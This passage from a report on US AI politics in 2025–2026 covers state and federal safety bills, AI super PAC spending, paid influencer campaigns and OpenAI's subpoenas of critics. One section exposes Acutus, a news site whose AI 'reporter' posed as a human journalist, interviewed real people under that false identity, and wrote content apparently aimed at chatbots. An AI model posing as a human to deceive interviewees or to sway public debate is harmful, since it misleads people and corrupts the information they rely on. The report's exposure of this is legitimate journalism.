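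Anthropic had meanwhile been circulating its own confidential bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. The Senate draft would let the government block a model and leave the company to appeal, while Anthropic's bill would require the government to go to court first and show an imminent catastrophic risk. That would protect companies from arbitrary decisions like the one about Fable 5, but evidence of danger might come too late, since models are tested before release so that action can be taken before harm is imminent.

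Safety advocates called Anthropic's leaked AI safety bill weaker than the main one already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). They objected that evaluators would not need a licence. The Obernolte–Trahan draft had included licensing to stop companies from hiring the most lenient auditor. Anthropic's bill would also have overridden some state laws. The company replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

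The leak damaged Anthropic's standing with people who had counted it as an ally because it had opposed the moratorium and endorsed SB 53. The bill was at most a partial reversal, because Anthropic had said since 2024 that it wanted rules that left companies a good deal of freedom, and it had long preferred a federal standard. Circulating a draft privately is also ordinary lobbying, but an AI company had written a bill to regulate its own industry, and the public could not judge it until somebody leaked it.

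### The laws New York and Illinois passed

While Congress argued, two more states adopted frontier safety laws. New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Its sponsors were State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, whose later run for Congress drew heavy spending from the AI industry. The version the legislature passed would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

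Technology companies and investors pressed Governor Kathy Hochul to veto or weaken the bill. Andreessen Horowitz and the AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that includes Meta and IBM, both opposed it. The AI Alliance called it unworkable and paid for advertisements against it. Hochul proposed replacing most of the text with language from SB 53, and the sponsors won back some of their provisions in negotiations. She signed the bill in December 2025, days after Trump's order, once legislators had agreed to pass her changes early the next year.

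The ban on releasing dangerous models was removed, and the maximum fines fell to $1 million and $3 million. The main duties now apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The sponsors kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, compared with 15 days in California. New York's financial regulator gained an office to oversee the law, with some power to write rules. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result and repeated their calls for a federal law.

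The industry got much of what it wanted in New York, but it is uncertain how much of that was due to its lobbying. Hochul could also say that she was matching California, as companies complaining about a patchwork of state laws had asked states to do. But by copying SB 53, she weakened the argument that frontier developers needed Congress to protect them from conflicting state rules.

Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). California had dropped this requirement after the veto of SB 1047. Bullock considered the Illinois audits well designed for a state law but doubted that they would work for long. The standards are general, such as "best practices", and the law gives no agency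 explicit power to write more detailed rules. Each company also pays its own auditor, so auditors could compete to give their clients the least trouble.

The state laws also changed what companies had to offer Congress in return for overriding them. In 2025 the companies had asked for an override without offering anything in return, but a year later the leading House bill included audits and large fines. Obernolte and Trahan copied some of their transparency rules almost word for word from SB 53. Mythos was also part of the reason for the change, and its effect is hard to separate from that of the state laws. But the sponsors would have had much less to copy if the 2025 moratorium had passed.

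### Congress in early December 2026

Pressure for a federal law grew in the autumn. On 16 September, Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led members of both parties in asking House leaders to act immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reported the same day that lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI development but might not do so quickly.

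By early December Congress had passed neither an override nor a federal safety law for frontier models. Democrats had won both chambers and will take control in January. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) predicted that the elections would not end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Trump can still veto whatever the new Congress passes. The RAISE Act and the Illinois law take effect on 1 January 2027, two days before the old Congress ends and its unfinished bills expire.

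## Industry money in the 2026 US elections

In August 2025, a few weeks after the Senate voted 99–1 to drop the moratorium on state AI laws, technology investors and executives launched a network of super PACs called Leading the Future. Its leaders said "a vast force" was trying to slow AI down and that they would be the "counterforce" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz*). Supporters of AI regulation set up a rival network, Public First, a few months later. AI super PACs spent $79 million on the 2026 elections, most of it before November (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*).

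### The Fairshake model

Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a network of super PACs that cryptocurrency companies and investors had used in the 2024 elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as building a very large fund, giving to allies and potential allies in both parties, and spending heavily against a few candidates who want to regulate the industry. Andreessen Horowitz was one of Fairshake's largest donors. Josh Vlasto, a former Democratic aide who was also a Fairshake spokesman, runs Leading the Future with the Republican consultant Zac Moffatt.

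In 2024, Fairshake targeted two Democrats as a warning to other politicians. It spent $10 million against Katie Porter, who lost the primary for a Senate seat in California, and it helped defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a cryptocurrency sceptic. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake announced Brown was leaving "thanks to our efforts".

Announcements like this are aimed mainly at other politicians. A legislator who fears Brown's fate may drop a bill before the industry spends anything against them. That can make the method cheap, but its influence is hard to measure because nobody records the bills that legislators decide not to introduce.

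### Money raised, promised and spent

Leading the Future's main super PAC passed money to two others: Think Big, which backs Democrats, and American Mission, which backs Republicans. Late in the campaign the network added Building the Future to back candidates who supported data centers. The network also has a nonprofit arm, Build American AI, which does not have to name its donors.

Nearly all the money from named donors came from four people. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a tracker that the writer Molly White compiles from federal filings, lists $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and his co-founder Ben Horowitz. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave another $25 million. The other named donors, including the AI company Perplexity and the investor Ron Conway, gave less than $1 million combined.

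These gifts add up to about $76 million. The tracker's total is $80.8 million, but it appears to double-count the $5 million that the main committee passed to Think Big.

In January 2026 the network said that its committees and nonprofit had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but its main super PAC reported $50.3 million for that period, according to NOTUS. By April the network was claiming more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

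Pledges that had not yet been paid probably explain much of the gap. Andreessen and Horowitz did not pay the second half of their $50 million until February 2026. Leading the Future had said that the Brockmans would also give $50 million, but in June Brockman told OpenAI staff that the couple had no plans to give more than the first $25 million (Stan 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). Some of the rest of the gap may be money that went straight to the nonprofit.

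The network spent $37.6 million supporting or opposing candidates for Congress, less than a third of the $125 million it had claimed. Some of its spending is hard to trace. It routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis.

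By February 2026, Meta had set up four political committees of its own to target state politicians, with an initial budget of about $65 million. One covered California, one financed spending in other states, one backed Republicans and one backed Democrats. The $79 million total covers only House and Senate races, so it excludes any Meta spending on state races.

The Campaign Legal Center, which wants stricter limits on political money, gives a higher figure in *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). It counts over $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and nonprofits. The figure includes Anthropic's gifts, so it is not a total for opponents of regulation, and it measures donations rather than the groups' spending on candidates.

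### Public First and Anthropic

Public First's co-founders include Brad Carson, the former congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation. Like its rival, Public First has one arm for each party. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action. According to WYSU (2026), the company said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" and complained of the "vast resources" on the other side.

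Sledge reports that Anthropic does not allow its money to be spent on elections. That restriction matters less than it seems to, because receiving millions for other work lets an organization spend more of its remaining money on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave the network $1 million. Obeying the rules it was asking for would cost Anthropic something, but it could gain if competitors had to adopt practices it already followed.

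Smaller groups joined the same side. The Guardrails Alliance describes itself as workers and activists who want stronger AI rules. In July, some of OpenAI's staff announced that they would jointly give it over $200,000, putting them at odds with their company's president. Another super PAC, You Can Push Back, worked mainly on AI regulation but got its money from the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, so a donor's industry does not always show what the money was for.

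### The primary in New York's 12th District

Leading the Future chose to make an example of Alex Bores, the New York Assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act. Bores was running in the Democratic primary for a safe seat in Manhattan. The network spent $8.2 million against him through Think Big and nothing against any other candidate in the 2026 elections.

Bores's pro-regulation supporters outspent Leading the Future by more than half, even by the lowest estimate. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, puts Public First's spending for Bores at about $15 million. Sledge's total of $21.3 million for the two networks implies about $13 million. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, counts $19 million from all the super PACs that favoured AI safety.

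Think Big's advertisements attacked Bores over immigration, an important issue for Democratic voters in Manhattan. He had once worked for Palantir, a data analysis company that supplied software to the federal immigration enforcement agency. Bores replied that he had left Palantir because of its work for the agency. Joe Lonsdale, a backer of Leading the Future, the network behind the advertisements, had co-founded Palantir, which helped make him rich.

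Bores lost on 23 June to another Assembly member, Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers. "I won't be taking my cues from either of you," he told the AI companies in his victory speech.

Neither network can easily take credit or blame for the result. Observers had expected Lasher to win, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg had contributed $10 million to support him. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, Nathan Calvin, the lawyer who worked on SB 1047, says that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him "within a few thousand votes" of the seat. That is possible, but the advertising in Bores's favour, worth at least $13 million, probably raised his support too.

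If Leading the Future wanted a representative who would oppose AI regulation, it gained nothing, though its spending may still have served as a warning. Adam Kovacevich, who leads Chamber of Progress, a trade group that opposed SB 1047, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly "about sending a signal to other politicians." But those politicians could also learn from this race that sponsoring an AI law may bring both $8 million in attacks and a larger sum in support. On the same day, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator who had refused White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, won his race for the Utah Senate after criticizing AI super PACs in his campaign.

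### Advertisements that left out AI

Like Think Big, other groups campaigned on subjects other than AI. In Texas, American Mission paid for an advertisement that called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology investment only as a way to "defeat China". It did not explicitly mention AI, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Political Bytes (2026) reports that advertisements from American Mission's network and Public First's network in Texas, North Carolina and New York concentrated on subjects such as immigration and health care.

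The networks had good reason to avoid the subject of AI. In a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues in importance, although it had risen faster than any other. In an NBC News poll in March, 57% of voters thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits.

The networks' federal filings listed most of the donors to these committees. But a voter who saw only the name American Mission at the end of an advertisement could not have known from it that AI investors had paid for the advertisement.

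The early primaries went reasonably well for Leading the Future. Gober won his nomination, and so did Laurie Buckhout, a North Carolina Republican whom the network supported with about $500,000. Public First spent $1.6 million on Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat who led by just over 1,000 votes after the count, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). The money may have affected such a close race, but nobody can show that it did. Later in March, the AI and cryptocurrency industries "spent big and lost often" in the Illinois primaries, Fortune (2026) reported. Their most expensive defeat was in the Senate primary, where the cryptocurrency industry spent $10.3 million.

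### The general election

Leading the Future spent much less freely after the New York primary. It had $31 million available in July, and Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) suggested that the heaviest spending might be ahead. But by 26 October it had put only $7.4 million into the general election and still held $34 million. Sledge found that AI super PACs as a whole had put just 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races.

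Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that campaigns against corporate money in politics, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked data centers. Fear of a backlash is a plausible explanation, particularly after Lasher won applause for criticizing both sides' money. But a network that wants allies in Congress also has reason to support candidates who are certain to win, whatever the public thinks of AI.

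The largest exception was the Senate race in South Carolina, where Leading the Future spent about $5 million on the Republican Darline Graham, some of it during her primary runoff. Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". Graham had received over three times as much from pro-AI groups as any other candidate, according to *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026).

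Fairshake did even worse in Ohio, where Sherrod Brown, whose defeat it had celebrated two years earlier, returned to the Senate despite $64 million in cryptocurrency spending against him. Brown's win weakened Fairshake's threat, on which Leading the Future had modelled itself, although the money spent against him was not AI money.

Headlines often combined cryptocurrency and AI money. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the side backed by this money lost nine of the first twelve competitive races decided. That side spent $74.7 million on the nine losses, including $64 million on the Ohio race alone. About $170 million of the $250 million in the headline was cryptocurrency money.

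### Why win rates mislead

After the election, a Fairshake spokesman said the network had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. According to White's breakdown, most of these wins came in races where its candidate was the clear or likely favourite. Fairshake won all 74 of those races, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million it spent went to losing sides.

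In a hypothetical example, a super PAC gives $100,000 to each of 18 candidates in safe seats and $4 million to each of two candidates in contested seats who have an even chance of winning. All the candidates in safe seats win, and both candidates in contested seats lose.

| | Safe seats | Contested seats | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates supported | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Money spent | $1.8 million | $8 million | $9.8 million |
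| Winners | 18 | 0 | 18, or 90% |
| Money spent on winners | $1.8 million | $0 | $1.8 million, or 18% |
| Winners to expect if it had spent nothing | 18 | 1 | 19, or 95% |

The super PAC can advertise a 90% win rate even though it lost the only two races its spending could have affected. The candidates it backed would probably have done at least as well without that spending.

The share of money spent on losing candidates can also be misleading. Donors spend most on candidates at risk of losing. Republicans also had a bad year in 2026, and they received $18.8 million of Leading the Future's support, compared with $10.6 million for Democrats. Any network that favoured Republicans would have spent a lot on losing candidates that November.

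A seat that is safe in November may have had a close primary. Fox News reported that Leading the Future pledged $1.5 million for candidates facing primary challengers in three reliably Republican districts in Georgia, Montana and Iowa. If spending decides a primary like that, it also decides who takes the seat. White therefore counts contested primaries separately from safe ones, and uses the Cook Political Report's October ratings to decide which general elections were close, as Citation Needed's *Elections* explains.

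### Votes on data centers

Voters could express an opinion about AI more directly in local votes on data centers, the large computing facilities that train and run AI models. In April, residents of Festus, Missouri, voted out every council member up for re-election, a week after the council approved rules for a $6 billion data center, according to KCUR's *Voters in a Missouri town ousted every incumbent council member* (2026). The same day, Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted by about two to one to restrict future projects, the first vote of its kind according to Katzenberger's *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum* (2026). In June, Monterey Park, California, voted to ban data centers, with 86% support in the early count, Governing reported.

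In November, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. The result was lopsided partly because such measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already well organized. Still, a Gallup poll found that 70% of Americans opposed building data centers in their own area.

These votes show that the industry faced a second group of critics, with local grievances and often no connection to AI safety organizations. A campaign to defeat the legislators who wrote state safety laws had little to offer these critics. The votes do not show what people think of frontier safety laws. Gallup's respondents mostly objected on environmental or quality-of-life grounds, and someone can oppose a data center's use of water without caring whether AI companies hire outside auditors.

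Chow (2026) argues in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centers helped Democrats win. That may be true in some races, such as South Carolina's. But Democrats also gained in many contests where AI was a minor issue, and the president's party usually loses seats in midterms.

### How each side explained the result

Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts". It had spent $600,000 against Representative Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, who lost his seat. In North Carolina, Leading the Future had helped Buckhout in the primary. The Guardrails Alliance spent $612,000 against her, and she also lost.

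But the candidate on whom Public First had spent the most, Bores, had also lost. It had spent $960,000 on the primary campaign of Rhett Marques, an Alabama Republican who then lost in November in a district that the state had redrawn to favour his party. Stan notes that in the closest races, most of the Republicans whom either camp supported lost. Those losses seem to reflect a good year for Democrats more than voters' views on AI regulation.

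Leading the Future did not celebrate Bores's defeat in June. Vlasto said only that it would keep supporting candidates who wanted a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". That wording was closer to its critics' language than its launch promise to oppose policies that "stifle innovation". The group could point to many winners in November, since most of its general-election money went to safe seats. It still had just over $20 million.

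A month before the vote, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Politico that the AI industry's political spending was clearly not working. According to ИноСМИ's *Полное отсутствие понимания* (2026), a Russian translation of the interview, he added that money in politics would not improve people's attitudes to AI, and that the industry needed to solve the problems that actually worried them.

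Altman had reasons to keep his distance. Brockman's donations had angered OpenAI employees, and the company had already published a post saying that "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI". Altman was also judging the money by whether it made AI more popular. Fairshake's method relied only on politicians' fear of losing their seats, not on popularity, and by the end of 2026 politicians had less reason for that fear.

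## Paid supporters, influencers and legal pressure on AI critics

Federal filings show that Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future, had received $500,000 from the network's super PAC by the end of 2025. As a 501(c)(4) group, it does not have to disclose its other donors.

### Half a million "grassroots" supporters

In early 2026 Build American AI was promoting a list of more than 500,000 people whom it called "grassroots" advocates. According to Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*, by the beginning of March it had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on advertisements to find them. The advertisements, which were shown 10 to 12 million times, asked viewers for their contact details and urged them to help American AI companies "beat China" and keep jobs in the United States. Transformer's publisher gets some of its money from foundations that worry about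 AI risk, but the spending figures come from Google and Meta's advertising data.

If the advertisements produced the whole list, each name cost a little over a dollar. But that would mean one sign-up for every 20 to 24 views, an unusually high rate for online advertising, so some names may have come from elsewhere. Transformer concluded only that the advertisements appeared to be the main source. Leading the Future's leaders later said the group had close to 1 million supporters.

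Most of the names probably belong to real people, so this was not the crudest kind of astroturfing, but it is less clear what they thought they were supporting. One advertisement said "Congress must act now", and another asked viewers to back President Trump's call for a national standard. Someone who wanted strict federal rules could easily have signed up. But the group's website offered supporters a letter to send to legislators that said "let's clear away unnecessary regulations". The network had not explained in any detail what its national standard would contain.

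Build American AI and Leading the Future did not answer Transformer's questions about the campaign. Brad Carson, who helps lead the rival network Public First, dismissed the list as "vaporware". However, advocacy groups of every kind buy advertisements to build mailing lists, and a person who responds to one may hold a real opinion. Counting how many of these people later called or wrote to a legislator when nobody had paid to reach them would be a better measure than counting names.

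The cryptocurrency industry had already shown how useful such a list can be. Coinbase, the largest American cryptocurrency exchange, created a 501(c)(4) group called Stand With Crypto, which gave candidates letter grades for their positions on cryptocurrency. The group set up local chapters whose members contacted their representatives, and it organized at least four visits to the Capitol. It often worked towards the same ends as Fairshake, the super PAC network that Leading the Future copied. The two had no formal connection, but Coinbase was among Fairshake's largest donors. Many people credit the strategy to Chris Lehane, a former Clinton White House lawyer who now runs OpenAI's global affairs.

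Few of Stand With Crypto's members became serious organizers. Transformer argues that they helped anyway, because politicians could no longer treat cryptocurrency policy as the concern of a few rich executives without seeming to dismiss their own constituents. Reporters who doubted that many "crypto voters" existed also had to mention the group's membership figures. Ordinary supporters are even more useful to AI companies, since voters in both parties resent the influence of technology executives.

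### Influencers and the China message

In May 2026 the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that Build American AI was also behind a campaign to pay social media influencers. The campaign promoted American AI and presented China's progress as a threat, according to IBTimes UK's summary of the investigation, *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*. The campaign encouraged influencers to talk about what Chinese AI could mean for American jobs, data privacy and national security.

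The group's vendors looked for "left-of-center" influencers, and viewers on TikTok and Instagram were not told they were watching advertisements, according to The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026). The Tech Oversight Project campaigns for tighter control of technology companies, and the public record does not fully support its headline. The network's known backers include OpenAI's president and a co-founder of Palantir, but they gave as individuals. Either company could also have given to Build American AI without anyone finding out, which is a reason for suspicion but does not show that either did.

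Using influencers makes sense for the same reason that Monsanto preferred a professor to its own staff. Many viewers on the left would have discounted an advertisement from investors who had supported Donald Trump.

The federal rule on paid endorsements covers products, not policy, so it does not apply to a video about the importance of beating China. Social media platforms have their own rules on labelling paid posts, but they rely largely on creators to declare the payment. Viewers needed to know about the money to judge why somebody who usually discussed other things had taken up AI policy, even if the influencer was sincerely worried about China and the worry was justified.

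### A news site with an artificial reporter

In April 2026 a reporter named Michael Chen emailed Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode (formerly Encode Justice), which had co-sponsored SB 1047. Chen said he was writing a story about a Tennessee AI bill for The Wire by Acutus and wanted a comment. He had already chosen a loaded headline and offered only a written interview. Calvin forwarded the email to Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, a small group that monitors AI companies.

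Johnston found no trace of a Michael Chen connected to Acutus. *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* describes how he then examined the site, which had published 94 articles since December 2025 without naming any writer or editor. He ran all of them through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. It classified 69% as entirely AI-generated and another 28% as partly so. These results alone would not prove much, because detectors can be wrong and may also flag a human writer's draft that was polished with AI.

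The site's code was much better evidence. Every visitor's browser downloaded the code for the page where Acutus's operators prepared articles. The page included a box for background information "for the AI to use", a button marked "Generate Story Draft" and a place to suggest questions for an "AI interviewer". Other text in the code referred to interviews that an "agent" would submit. Michael Chen was therefore almost certainly a program, which would explain why he could not talk on the phone.

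Acutus had also left its article database open to the public. The records showed that a program reviewed each draft and listed problems for somebody to resolve. Typically, the last problem was resolved 44 seconds after the first, and the article went online ten seconds later. A person may have clicked the buttons, but hardly had time to check the facts. When Acutus published the 94 articles, the program had 42 of them marked as needing revision.

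Acutus deceived people who had nothing to do with AI policy. Joseph Fuller, a Harvard Business School professor, wrote that he was pleased to have shared his thoughts with "a number of independent journalists" for an article about hiring. The site also put pressure on a critic's income. John Sherman, an AI safety advocate, had suggested on his podcast that people would burn down data centers if they understood the risks of AI. The remark deserved criticism, but Acutus then named the clients of Sherman's separate video business and asked them whether they would keep working with him.

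The site's operators and funders are harder to identify. Johnston's case depends on a chain of connections, some much stronger than others.

| Connection | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Acutus used AI to write articles and conduct interviews | Site code, article records and detector results | Shown |
| Novus Public Affairs, a Republican public relations firm, ran Acutus | Its president, Patrick Hynes, wrote or shared two of the only four posts on X that linked to the site; Acutus quoted him and favoured some of his clients | Inferred, with good reason |
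| Novus worked for Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm | Novus's published list of clients | Acknowledged by Novus |
| Targeted Victory is close to Leading the Future | Its chief executive, Zac Moffatt, co-founded the network | Shown |
| Leading the Future paid for Acutus's articles on AI | Similar arguments and the connections above | Inferred, with no record of a payment |
| OpenAI paid for or knew about them | Its president's donations and Lehane's reported role in setting up the network | Inferred, with little direct evidence |

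In Johnston's article, neither Hynes, Targeted Victory nor OpenAI admits to being behind the site. The headline calls Leading the Future "OpenAI's super PAC", but about two-thirds of the money from the network's named donors came from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. OpenAI has said that no outside political group speaks for it. Nothing in the code shows that Acutus used an OpenAI model. Using one would have broken the company's rule against using its products for political campaigning.

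Johnston himself suggests a simpler explanation, that the site was a publicity service for many customers. The rest of its output fits this. Only about 15% of the articles concerned AI, and others favoured drug manufacturers, the cryptocurrency industry, estate agents, cinemas and several Republican candidates for the Senate. Targeted Victory may have bought articles for Leading the Future, but it has other clients, and Hynes may simply have shared the network's views.

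Johnston had reason to think badly of OpenAI, which had subpoenaed him the year before. His article does not mention the subpoena, though it does say that an anonymous account had been attacking him. One reader complained in the comments that Model Republic, the newsletter that published the investigation, did not say on its "about" page who wrote it. But anyone could check the code and the database, so the findings about how Acutus worked do not depend on trusting Johnston.

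Acutus had few human readers. Its operators gave AI companies' web crawlers generous access and added files meant to help chatbots read the site, so they may have intended it for AI systems instead. The invented commentators who attacked Ignacio Chapela in 2001 had to reach scientists through an email list. A similar campaign today could reach people through a chatbot's answers, even if they never saw the name of the site behind them.

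### OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits

In 2025, OpenAI demanded documents from several of its critics in its own name. The demands arose from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit and later started a competitor, xAI. Musk was trying to stop OpenAI from restructuring its for-profit business. He also led a $97.4 billion offer to buy the company in February 2025. OpenAI countersued, accusing him of harassment, and its counterclaims let it subpoena outsiders for relevant documents.

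In August, a sheriff's deputy came to Calvin's home with a subpoena as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner, according to Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*. Encode, which had filed an amicus brief (a written argument from an outside party) supporting some of Musk's claims, also received a subpoena. So did Johnston and The Midas Project, although they had filed nothing in the case.

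OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later published the nine requests to Encode, and thezvi, in *OpenAI #15*, transcribed them. Six concerned Musk, his possible allies or attempts to buy OpenAI. The other three went much further:

- a list of everyone who had given Encode money, with amounts and dates;
- all of its documents about OpenAI's governance and any change to it;
- "All Documents and Communications concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI".

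The California legislature was still considering SB 53 when the deputy arrived. Calvin accused OpenAI of using an unrelated lawsuit to intimidate people trying to regulate it. He said that Musk had never funded Encode or spoken to its staff. In its subpoena to Johnston, OpenAI did not mention the bill but asked for everything he had on its governance and investors. Johnston said this amounted to asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee he had spoken to about the restructuring. If OpenAI had only asked whether Musk funded him, he would have answered "man I wish", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

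OpenAI said it wanted to know whether competitors were paying its critics. One of its lawyers, Ann O'Leary, complained that the groups would "duck, dodge, bob, and weave" when asked about their funding, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. Kwon called the subpoenas routine and said lawyers usually begin with broad requests and then negotiate. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53. But the company had asked Governor Newsom to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined a European code of practice. Calvin thought this could have exempted OpenAI from much of the law.

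The suspicion about Musk had some basis. According to Fortune (2026), court filings indicated that he had approached Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about financing a takeover of OpenAI, though neither Zuckerberg nor Meta signed up to it. Musk had also given $10 million in 2015 to the Future of Life Institute, which the subpoena to Encode named. But the evidence against the nonprofits was thin. OpenAI suspected one critical group, CANI, partly because its chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place. The owners, an elderly couple, explained the name by saying that their road used to be called Tesla Street.

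Kwon's point about negotiation is reasonable, but a group with three full-time employees has to pay a lawyer to negotiate. It also does not explain why OpenAI needed Encode's messages about a transparency bill to defend itself against Musk. Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI, argued that companies very rarely subpoena a nonprofit for filing an amicus brief, and that Encode had included information about its funding in its brief. He pointed out that three of the other recipients had not filed a brief. All of the groups had, however, campaigned against the restructuring, and Page had worked with several of them on that campaign.

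The breadth and timing of the requests do not prove that OpenAI's leaders intended to frighten anyone. Timothy Lee, a journalist who had covered such cases for 20 years, could not remember a company behaving this way, but he thought OpenAI might have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. That explanation became harder to accept when Kwon defended the requests after reading the complaints. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and said he was possibly risking his career by saying so.

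Robert Ross, who had served on a commission that advised OpenAI on its charitable work, also criticized the subpoenas, calling them "distressing", according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). The San Francisco Foundation, a large charity, had also received one. But OpenAI's nonprofit arm gave $450,000 to PICO California, a member of the main coalition scrutinizing the restructuring, and PICO said it would stay in the coalition.

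The subpoenas produced little. Encode objected, handed over no documents and, according to Calvin, never heard back. In late August, a magistrate judge had already told OpenAI to wait before seeking more evidence about Musk's offer and Meta's possible role in it (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). By October, Kwon was saying the period for gathering evidence had closed. Newsom signed SB 53 in September, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware conditionally approved the restructuring a month later.

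Musk lost his case in May 2026. The jury found that he had sued too late and did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose, according to Fortune (2026). On a web page about the dispute, OpenAI says the jury reached its verdict "after carefully weighing all the evidence", which makes the verdict sound like a judgment on the whole case. On the same page, OpenAI accuses Musk of running a smear campaign through intermediaries but does not mention Encode or The Midas Project.

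U.S. Right to Know had made similarly broad requests when it sought the emails of 40 scientists, but those scientists worked for public universities, whose records any citizen has a legal right to see. Calvin and Johnston worked for private organizations, and some of the people who had written to them were current or former OpenAI employees with good reason to keep their names from the company.

### Paid creators and a dominant donor on the safety side

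AI safety advocates pay for online content too. The Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 letter calling for a pause, runs the Digital Media Accelerator, which funds people who make videos, podcasts and other material about the risks of AI. Most of the institute's wealth comes from cryptocurrency that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, donated in 2021.

The institute advertises the programme and invites applications, so its role is much easier to discover than Build American AI's part in the influencer campaign. But someone who sees a single video will learn about the grant only if the creator mentions it. Many of the creators probably worried about AI before they applied, just as Kevin Folta supported GM crops before Monsanto called him. But a creator who lives on such grants also has a reason to keep finding AI alarming, and viewers can allow for that only if they know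 about the funding.

Transformer noted that Public First Action, the Public First network's nonprofit, described itself as fighting "Big Tech" when its only disclosed donor was Anthropic, a company then worth $380 billion. Anthropic announced the gift itself, but "Big Tech" is a misleading name for the opponent when one large AI company is paying for a campaign against the political allies of another.

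Dependence on one donor could also make Public First slow to criticize Anthropic, and their interests do not always match. Carson's other group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, campaigned against a federal override of state AI laws, while Anthropic's draft bill contained one.

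## How critics were described and how they answered

Public First had a convenient name for its opponents, "Big Tech", and accelerationists had one for AI safety advocates, "doomers". Promoters of GM food and nanotechnology had described their critics in similar ways. The table gives examples of five common charges.

| Charge against critics | GM food | Nanotechnology | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are against science | "unfounded, unscientific fears" (President George W. Bush on European governments, May 2003) | "a group that fights against technology" (Mihail Roco on the ETC Group, about 2003) | a campaign "against technology and against life" (Marc Andreessen, October 2023) |
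| Their fears are science fiction | No clear example; a critic coined "Frankenfood" in 1992 | "Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions" (Mark Modzelewski, late 2003) | "sci-fi doom" (the political scientist Emma Hoes, April 2025) |
| They serve hidden funders or their own interests | "not exactly what you'd call an unbiased writer" ("Mary Murphy" on Ignacio Chapela, November 2001) | "a great way to raise new funds" (Modzelewski on Greenpeace, 2003) | a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (David Sacks on Anthropic, October 2025) |
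| They deny benefits to the poor or sick | a "crime against humanity" (Nobel laureates on opposition to Golden Rice, June 2016) | No clear example | "a form of murder" (Andreessen on deaths that AI could have prevented, October 2023) |
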